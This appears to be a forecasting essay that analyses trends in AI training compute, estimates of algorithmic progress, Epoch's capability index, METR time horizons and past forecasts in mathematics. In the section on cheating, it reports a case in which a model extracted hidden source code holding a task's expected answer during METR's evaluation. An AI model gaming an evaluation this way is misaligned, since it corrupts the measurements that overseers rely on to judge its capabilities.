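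Epoch AI expects a slowdown because each tenfold increase in scale lengthens the time between starting a project and deploying the model, and because investors who face bills of hundreds of billions of dollars will want to see returns on one step before they pay for the next. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, converted OpenAI's own spending forecast into FLOP and found that compute growth continues at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* argues that, without a transformative commercial success, funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029, and repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute would then take until about 2050.

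Two more years of growth at 0.6–0.7 OOMs a year would add 1.2–1.4 OOMs by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's summary of trends projects that current growth will continue through 2030, which would add as much as 2.8 OOMs. The lower estimate looks more likely, since limits on run length, chip supply and money all start to matter by 2028 or soon after. After that, growth would slow to about 0.4 OOMs a year at the present pace of chip production. With flat spending, the chips bought each year would still improve by 0.17 OOMs.

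### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Algorithms have no meter on them, so researchers infer their progress from the record of published models. The standard way is to add time to a scaling law. Anson Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 with hundreds of language models. In the notation of the last section, their equation, which Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, sets out, is

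L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−at) + (B / D^β) × e^(−bt)

where t is the number of years since a reference date. The constants a and b measure how fast the two error terms shrink each year when the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, stay the same.

Suppose, for example, that α = β = 0.3 and a = b = 0.165. A network trained a year later, with the same size and the same amount of data, then has about 15% less error above the floor, because e^(−0.165) is 0.85. To match last year's error instead, a developer can reduce both network size N and data D to e^(−0.165/0.3), or 0.58, of their old values. Compute is proportional to N × D, so it falls to 0.58 × 0.58, or about a third, which means algorithmic progress is threefold a year.

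Ho and colleagues' central estimate is also threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade. On updated data, the 95% interval is 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

The alternative, used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is to fit a line through models of equal capability that took less and less compute to train. Aaron Scher also used this method in 2025 and got a median estimate of 16-fold progress a year. Each line usually rests on a handful of models, so some are absurdly steep. One of Scher's implies 30,000-fold progress a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for twelve months, progress would be 5¹²-fold, or about 244 million-fold.

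Ho collected these estimates in a 2026 review for Epoch AI and added a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of two- to fiftyfold. The last column of the table below shows how long a 6-OOM gap would take to close if training compute kept growing by 0.7 OOMs a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Growth a year | OOMs a year | Years to close 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Network design and training recipe, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 0.32 | 5.9 |
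| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3-fold | 0.48 | 5.1 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 3.5-fold | 0.54 | 4.8 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold (10 and 20 by other methods) | 0.78 | 4.1 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | 10-fold | 1.00 | 3.5 |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 16-fold | 1.20 | 3.2 |

### Why the estimates differ so widely

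The estimates differ partly because the studies count different things. Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training, but much of the improvement since then has come from post-training, the later stages in which developers use methods such as reinforcement learning to make a model reason, use tools and follow instructions. On science and mathematics benchmarks, the first reasoning models improved about as much as they would have with ten times the pre-training compute, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's review. That was a single jump, and nobody outside the companies has enough data to say how fast post-training improves from year to year.

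*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies 4.5-fold annual growth in compute by threefold algorithmic progress to estimate that effective compute grows more than tenfold a year. It then multiplies by another three for post-training improvements, which brings the total to more than thirtyfold. The post-training figure comes from Anthropic, which called it an informal estimate and gave no reasoning for it.

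Matching an existing capability is also easier than reaching it first. A trend line through models at a fixed level of capability shows how little compute later developers need to match an earlier result. They can do this partly by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. By the usual accounting, that is a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, because the teacher's training compute doesn't count. But distillation can't take a developer beyond the capabilities of the best existing teacher. A forecaster predicting when a frontier lab will first train a model capable of transformative research should therefore discount the rates of progress estimated from such trend lines, although they are the right ones for predicting how soon others will follow.

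The estimated pace of algorithmic progress also depends on the test. In earlier work on image recognition, Epoch AI found that the estimate varied about tenfold between easy and hard performance thresholds. Early models might have needed arbitrarily large amounts of compute to reach a hard threshold, so nearly all the progress counts as algorithmic. Developers also train with popular benchmarks in mind, and any gain that doesn't carry over to other work inflates the estimate.

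Comparing two models trained with similar compute avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI used the way MMLU scores rise with compute among other GPT models to estimate that the difference corresponds to progress of two- to fivefold a year, or 32-fold to about 3,000-fold over five years. This is good evidence that progress was fast, but the range is too wide to give more than a rough idea of the rate.

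### When better labs choose different amounts of compute

Ho and colleagues assume in their equation that all labs have equally good algorithms at a given date. But some labs have better methods than others, and Whitfill points out that labs choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. This can bias the estimate in either direction.

If the labs with the best methods also train on the most data, their models are better for both reasons, but the statistician observes only the data. He therefore attributes the whole improvement to data and overestimates β, which makes his estimate of algorithmic progress, b/β, too low. The opposite could also happen. If Anthropic's methods were good enough to beat xAI's with a modest amount of data, and Anthropic cared only about having the better model, it would have no reason to use more. Extra data would then look less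 useful than it is, so the estimate of β would be too low and the estimate of algorithmic progress too high.

Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% a year when he set the correlation between quality of methods and quantity of data at 0.5, and 93% when he set it at −0.5. More extreme correlations produced errors of up to a factor of four. The size of these errors depends on how much labs differ within a year, which Whitfill had to assume.

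One piece of evidence suggests that selection makes the 2024 study overstate progress. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37, whereas the study's fit gives about 0.04. If selection explains the whole difference, the study overstates progress about ninefold on a logarithmic scale. Dividing the logarithm of the threefold annual rate by nine leaves growth of about 13% a year, or 0.05 OOMs.

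A rate of 13% a year is too low to believe. It would have given gpt-oss-20b less than a twofold advantage over GPT-3, and the gap between their scores is far larger than that. Ho and colleagues attribute their low β to the size of the models in their data, and Whitfill himself calls the ninefold figure a first pass. It is more plausible that progress has been overstated than that it has been overstated by this much. Transformer reports that in 2025 xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. One analyst said xAI had tried to brute-force a result. This looks like Whitfill's case of overstated progress, though the evidence covers only one year and a few companies.

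Either way, collecting more published models won't remove the bias. Whitfill recommends experiments, in which the researcher sets the compute and the algorithm independently.

### Innovations that pay off only at scale

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran such experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Going from an LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, to a modern transformer with all its refinements reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold at this scale, far less than 22,000-fold. Multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

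They found most of the missing gain by training the two designs at a range of sizes. Adding compute improved the transformer faster than the LSTM. To reach an easy error level, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much.

Suppose the error above the floor falls as C^(−0.065) for the old method and as C^(−0.093) for the new one. The second exponent is the one Gundlach and colleagues measured for a modern transformer, and the first is an illustration. The factor by which switching reduces the compute needed then grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.065/0.093), or C^0.3, so it doubles with every extra OOM. Without any further innovation, a method that cuts compute tenfold in a small experiment would cut it 640-fold at a scale six OOMs larger.

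Extended to the scale of notable models in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, their results add up as follows.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Does it grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 | Yes |
| Balancing model size and data correctly | 3.7 | Yes |
| Everything else they tested or took from the literature | 2.6 | No |
| Total | about 3,360 | |

The second row refers to a correction DeepMind made with Chinchilla in 2022. Developers following an earlier scaling law had been putting too much of their extra compute into larger models and too little into more data, a mistake that wasted more compute as compute budgets rose.

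The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better training data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small innovations could make up the difference. Their own total is also uncertain, because they trained no LSTM with more than about 10¹⁷ FLOP. They got the 352-fold gain by extending a straight line by five OOMs, and a small error in its slope would change the result a great deal. Epoch AI considers the extrapolation heroic but accepts the general finding, partly because earlier research also suggests that some network designs scale better than others.

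If the finding is right, forecasters have to ask which baseline they are measuring progress against. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of their network for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary transformer. The measured rate of progress is therefore zero when the ordinary transformer is the baseline.

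This matters for estimates like Cotra's, which state the requirement in FLOP using the methods of 2020. Developers already had transformers by then, so gains over the LSTM don't count. The remaining gains in the table multiply to less than tenfold by 2023 (3.7 × 2.6), whereas threefold progress a year would have given 27-fold. The true gain since 2020 is probably larger than tenfold, because the experiments leave out post-training and better data. But the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with compute. If a forecaster's rate of progress partly reflects that growing lead, applying it to a requirement for transformers counts some of the growth in compute twice.

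### Compute or algorithms

When the benefit of an algorithmic innovation depends on scale, its contribution to progress can't be separated from that of compute, so algorithms have no well-defined share. Most of the transformer's gain would never have appeared without the extra compute, and that compute would have improved models far less without the transformer.

Compute also helps researchers find better algorithms, because small tests can mislead. An innovation that works well only at scale may look mediocre in a small test. Many ideas also look good at small scale and then disappoint at larger scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 and is cited in Epoch AI's review.

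Whitfill and colleagues take this dependence furthest. In their model, new algorithms come from experiments, experiments take compute, and ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After a short adjustment, the model settles into

growth rate of algorithms = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up discovery, and β, which is unrelated to the exponent in the scaling law, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If compute grows half as fast, algorithms improve half as fast, and so do the capabilities that depend on both. One check compared larger and smaller models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms. Over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, log time horizon rose almost linearly with log compute, with a similar slope in both families.

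The check supports a steady link between compute and capability. The model also assumes that experiments, rather than the number and skill of researchers, limit algorithmic progress, and the check doesn't show this. Companies were hiring quickly in the same years, so the two explanations are hard to separate using the historical record. The assumption also rules out the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips, and Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on that question mixed.

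In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who lead the International AI Safety Report, conclude that AI models improved in 2025 largely without larger training runs. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25% that year. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that take experts hours or days, the best score rose from about 10% to about 25%. They attribute the improvements mostly to reinforcement learning that taught models to reason, and think developers probably have more such techniques to discover.

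Their observation about training runs is correct, but it doesn't show that compute mattered less, because OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025. Counts of pre-training FLOP leave out nearly all of that computing power, which went into experiments, reinforcement learning and longer answers. According to Transformer, the companies held back from larger runs because these would have tied up too many chips, while reasoning training offered similar gains for a small fraction of the cost. OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of the year, and a pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed about half of them, at least 200,000 and probably more, for three months. Epoch AI's researchers warned at the time that companies could not keep expanding post-training at that rate for much more than a year, because its cost was catching up with that of pre-training.

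Better data is the other likely explanation for 2025, and it doesn't clearly support either side of the argument. Epoch AI's review compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that came out almost six years later. At tenfold a year, the later model should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs aren't very different. Following the researcher Beren Millidge, the review credits much of the gain to training data, which developers now filter heavily, write partly with other models and aim at the tasks they care about. Surge AI, a company that supplies such data, had revenue of more than $1 billion. This explanation doesn't fully fit the evidence, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found rapid progress. If data is the main source, algorithmic progress could continue through a slowdown in compute for as long as developers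 can make or buy more data. Chan and colleagues note that the supply of text from the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace after 2028.

A forecast has to account for whether algorithmic progress would slow along with compute growth. Suppose the gap is 6 OOMs, compute grows by 0.7 OOMs a year until the end of 2028 and by 0.4 after that, and algorithmic progress starts at 0.5 OOMs a year. If neither slowed, the gap would close in 5 years. If only compute growth slowed, it would take 6 years, and if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, it would take a little over 7. A gap of 2 OOMs would close in 2028 in every case, before compute growth slowed.

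## Extrapolating benchmark scores and task length

Effective compute is an indirect guide to research ability, because nobody knows how much of it research requires. Forecasters can also extrapolate directly from successive models' test scores. Doing so over several years requires a scale that can still measure progress after models have mastered the older tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR's time horizon instead measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take skilled people.

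### One score from many benchmarks

A single benchmark shows progress only briefly. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, a good model and a superb one both score 100%, and models now pass through the range in between very quickly. Epoch AI therefore estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using a formula from educational testing:

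expected score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and the parameter a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones.

If an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 160, and a is 0.1 for both, a model with a capability of 145 should score 82% on the easy benchmark and 18% on the hard one. A model with a capability of 160 should score 95% and 50%. The 15-point gain in capability raises the easy score only a little and the hard score a lot, but the same gain can be calculated from either benchmark. The index can therefore compare models that took different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. Todd counted 37 benchmarks in the index in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a review of the evidence from spring 2026.

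Epoch AI sets the scale, whose units are arbitrary, by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026, both at 169. That is a gain of 20 points in the first 13 or 14 months and 19 points in the next 13 or so, about 17 points a year in both periods.

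In the formula, each extra point of capability multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant. If each extra OOM of effective compute also multiplies the odds by a constant, the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If effective compute grows by 1.2–1.7 OOMs a year (0.7 from training compute and 0.5–1.0 from algorithms), each OOM corresponds to 10–14 points. The true figure is probably lower, because models also gain points by reasoning for longer when they answer, which doesn't add to training compute. A forecaster could use this rate to convert a gap in points into OOMs, but nobody knows what score a model would need to do transformative research.

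### The speed-up that came with reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a change of pace on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, which tests models on writing machine-learning code for unusual problems. The researchers tried eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date. They fitted each curve to the earliest models, checked how well it predicted the following six months, then added one more model and repeated the process.

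Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI can't tell which of three changes was responsible, because developers made them all within a few months. They began training models to write out their reasoning, used far more reinforcement learning, and used more compute on each answer.

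WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under those limits. Of the four measures, WeirdML V2 is arguably the most like AI research, where problems are new and each attempt is expensive. However, the index covers only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a moderate speed-up could easily have gone unnoticed.

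The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* casts doubt on any such finding because no measure of AI has units that always represent the same increase in ability, as a thermometer's units do for heat. A line that bends upwards on one scale may be straight on another, equally reasonable scale. This is a fair objection, but three measures with different units all changed pace at about the same time, which would be an odd coincidence if the bend came only from the choice of scale. All three, however, rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and Epoch AI warns that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

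### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's scale has a unit that people already understand. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. Each model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

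chance of success = σ(b × log₂(H / t))

In this formula, t is the time a human takes to do a task, b is the steepness of the curve, and H is the 50% time horizon. When t equals H, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. METR gets the 80% horizon from the same curve.

The curve relating success rate to task length is shallow. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about one hour, so each doubling of task length cuts its odds of success by about a third. Extrapolating the curve to 99% reliability would give a horizon of around 11 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

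A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates vary from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelance contractor. METR says someone who already knows the code would often be faster.

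### From minutes to a work week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reported that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3, and that the trend might have sped up since 2024. It projected that, if the results held for real software work, AI would be able to do many tasks that take people a month within five years.

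Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for task length at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of 228 tasks, gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
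| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

Experienced forecasters were too cautious even when they knew this record. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon of any model would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would pass 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative. The task set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

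METR published a new version in November 2026, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. So the leading horizon reached the top of Cotra's likely range months early.

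### Extending the line to a month and a year

The extrapolation starts from a task length of 40 hours in September 2026. A work-month of about 167 hours is log₂(167/40) ≈ 2.1 doublings away, and a work-year of 2,000 hours is 5.6 doublings away. The table uses both the new doubling time and the original paper's, which was seven months.

| 50% horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
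|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | May 2028 | January 2030 |

The 2025 paper allowed five years for models to reach month-long tasks, but at the faster rate they would take about two. Both estimates are for a 50% success rate. If the 80% horizon stays at a twelfth of the 50% horizon, as it was for Opus 4.6, models will do month-long tasks with 80% reliability only when their 50% horizon reaches a year, in 2028 or 2030.

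The starting point is nearly as uncertain as the rate. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of about 12, which is equivalent to 13 months of progress if task length doubles every 3.6 months.

### Few long tasks, and models that cheat

Most of this uncertainty comes from a shortage of very long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the human times for the rest. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) said that no task was longer than 30 hours and that the choice of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty. METR also warned on its public page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November tasks extend the range, but Faisal reports that their human times are again mostly estimates. A work-week horizon therefore depends on human times that METR has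 estimated rather than measured.

Changing the tasks can change the results substantially. When METR replaced its first task set with its second, its horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. *How to game the METR plot* observes that the original set had only about six tasks of two to four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A developer could have raised its model's horizon noticeably just by training on such contests.

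The doubling time is much more robust than the horizons themselves. METR treats the average human time for each task as exact, although it is often based on a few attempts or a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty in the calculation. A systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, and counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all horizons equally doesn't change how long they take to double. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the times for long tasks too short compared with those for easy ones. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

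Cheating has become a bigger problem as models have improved. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because hardly any data remained for the longest tasks.

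The lowest and highest of these figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or well over a year of progress at the recent rate. METR endorsed none of them, and judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. That is sensible, but it means METR relied partly on the trend to interpret a measurement that should have tested it.

### Will the trend bend upwards?

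Extrapolating to a work-year assumes a constant doubling time, but many forecasters expect it to shrink. Todd gives their usual reason, which is that a model that can plan and correct its own mistakes well enough for a task of several weeks should also manage one of several months. If so, each doubling is easier than the one before. An AI that could do everything people do would also have no upper limit on its horizon, whereas with a constant doubling time the horizon always stays finite.

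A reader of Todd's article gave up this view during the preceding six months. The reader argued that, by the same logic, a junior developer who can deliver a major feature over several weeks should be about as good as a senior one at guiding a project of a million lines of code, but clearly isn't. Longer projects require different skills, such as foreseeing which design will still work two years later. This argument seems right about people. It is less clear for models, which may learn those skills from other data, but it does mean we can't assume that the bend must come.

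Small changes in the doubling time's trend barely affect near-term extrapolations but greatly affect longer ones. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the horizon reaches a work-year after about 20 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it gets there after about 16 months, and if each takes 10% longer, after about 26. In the shrinking case, all future doublings together take 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029. Forecast models that rely on time horizons are sensitive to the same assumption.

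Progress has clearly sped up once so far, around 2024. Todd considered whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos, in spring 2026, marked a second acceleration. Mythos appeared to represent six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, but it was on trend on Epoch AI's version. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance or an unusually large training run. The November doubling time supports that view. It was 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is between the 89 and 131 days that METR had reported in January. The time horizon is therefore still growing at the faster pace but has not visibly sped up again.

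METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

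The horizon grew faster after models left the easy stretch, although one might have expected growth to slow if that stretch had inflated the early trend. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly within the easy stretch, the horizon doubled about every six months. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, beyond that stretch, it doubled every three months or slightly more. Fithian's result thus strengthens the case that ability itself grew faster after reasoning models arrived. It is also a reason for caution about the next stretch, since nobody knows how difficulty grows between tasks that take a week and tasks that take a year.

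### Where no program can check the answer

Research differs from METR's tasks in more than length. Nearly all the tasks used to measure the trend have precise instructions and a program that scores the result, so they may be a poor guide to work where feedback comes late or is open to dispute.

METR included some judgement-heavy tasks in the November update to find out. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. The task resembles ordinary research planning. A good evaluation has to measure something that matters, be at a difficulty that separates current models, and have no loopholes. The designer learns whether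 it meets these requirements only after building and running it.

In the other test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human judgement is the only standard here, since nobody can compute the correct score for an argument. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had already used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments as one of five tasks for assessing the model's effect on AI research. The choice makes sense because researchers constantly have to decide whether a line of reasoning is good enough to justify an experiment.

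Results on designing evaluations are improving. METR placed models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", but two verbal grades a year apart are too few to establish a trend. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the shortfall.

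Epoch AI's staff found a similar pattern in their own work. They gave six models 11 tasks, including research design and short research reports, with about as much context as a new employee would get and one attempt at each. The leading models did best at coding and data analysis, and worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with the two models that then topped the ECI, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Neither they nor four others met the standard for an employee. Eleven tasks at one institute are a small sample, but they show that a model can have a record score on the index and still have weak research judgement.

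The author Ramez Naam criticizes these extrapolations in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He uses data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published on how their models do on tasks from their own employees. At 80% reliability, he derives horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. When he converts the same models' ECI scores into METR's units, the resulting horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

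Part of that gap comes from the conversion, which implies an 80% horizon of almost nine hours for OpenAI. If a model with a 50% horizon of one work week had a curve as shallow as that of Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon would be only about three hours, and the gap would be about twelvefold. Context accounts for some of the rest, since METR times newcomers, while employees know their own systems and need less time for the same job. Some tasks in the company data may also have been impossible, a possibility Naam discusses. A large gap probably remains, and METR's own caveats give reason to expect one. METR found in its 2025 paper that models do worse on messier tasks, and in later work that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

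### What horizon would a researcher have?

Even with perfect measurements, a forecaster would have to choose which horizon to use as the threshold. A research project can take a month or several years, so the threshold could be a work-month or a work-year. At the faster doubling time, choosing the work-year makes the forecast date 13 months later. Requiring 80% reliability adds another 13 months in either case.

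Task length may also be the wrong measure. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A year of research consists partly of short, independent tasks like these and partly of work in which each result changes what is worth trying next. If the short tasks make up most of the year, a model with a one-week horizon could do most of the work under a good supervisor. But if success depends on a few early choices, a model might fail at projects far shorter than its horizon.

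Horizons differ between fields as well. METR (2026) reported in a January note on the limits of its measure that horizons are fairly similar in mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes at making coffee in the real world. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's pay had no relation to how often a model succeeded, although higher-paid jobs presumably take people longer. METR couldn't explain why. These differences may matter little for AI research done entirely in software, but an AI assistant that handles week-long programming tasks and fumbles with lab equipment is not close to automating chemistry.

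METR can time professionals on tasks they can finish, but some research, such as an open problem that every mathematician who tried has failed to solve, has no human completion time to plot.

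## What the record in mathematics shows

In mathematics, AI has gone from answering school competition questions to finding results that generations of specialists failed to find. Forecasters can't measure how long an open problem takes a human to solve, because no human has solved it, but they can record the date when it is solved. They can therefore measure the gap between these two levels of ability in mathematics, whereas in other fields they have to guess it. They can also check how accurate earlier forecasts of the gap were.

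### Forecasts that came out too late

In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. The language models they tested got between 3% and 7% right. A computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%. Accuracy rose so slowly with model size that, if the trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to match the student. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that scaling up was impractical and that the field would probably need new algorithms.

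Jacob Steinhardt, one of the paper's co-authors, commissioned professional forecasters that summer to predict the best score. They expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that the second figure was so high. At the end of June 2022, Google's Minerva scored 50%.

Minerva had 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters, 23 orders of magnitude fewer than the extrapolation required for a lower score. Training it took only about ten times as much compute as training GPT-3. Google also trained it on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, had it write out its working, and took the most common answer from many attempts. With only one attempt per problem, it scored 34%. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that a larger model alone wouldn't be enough, but the other improvements came within about a year.

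Forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad went wrong in the same direction. In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects smoother progress than Yudkowsky, looked for a near-term question on which they disagreed and chose whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level by the 2025 Olympiad. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to participants in a large tournament, who included specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier questions.

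| Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | 40% on MATH would take 10³⁵ parameters | 50% with 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters |
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021 | 13% on MATH by June 2022, 52% by June 2025 | 50% in June 2022 |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | At least a 16% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 |
| Christiano, 2021 | 8% for gold, 4% for solving the hardest problem | Gold, but with the hardest problem unsolved |
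| Tournament specialists, 2022 | 8.6% for gold by 2025, median date 2030 | Gold in July 2025 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% for gold by 2025, median date 2035 | Gold in July 2025 |

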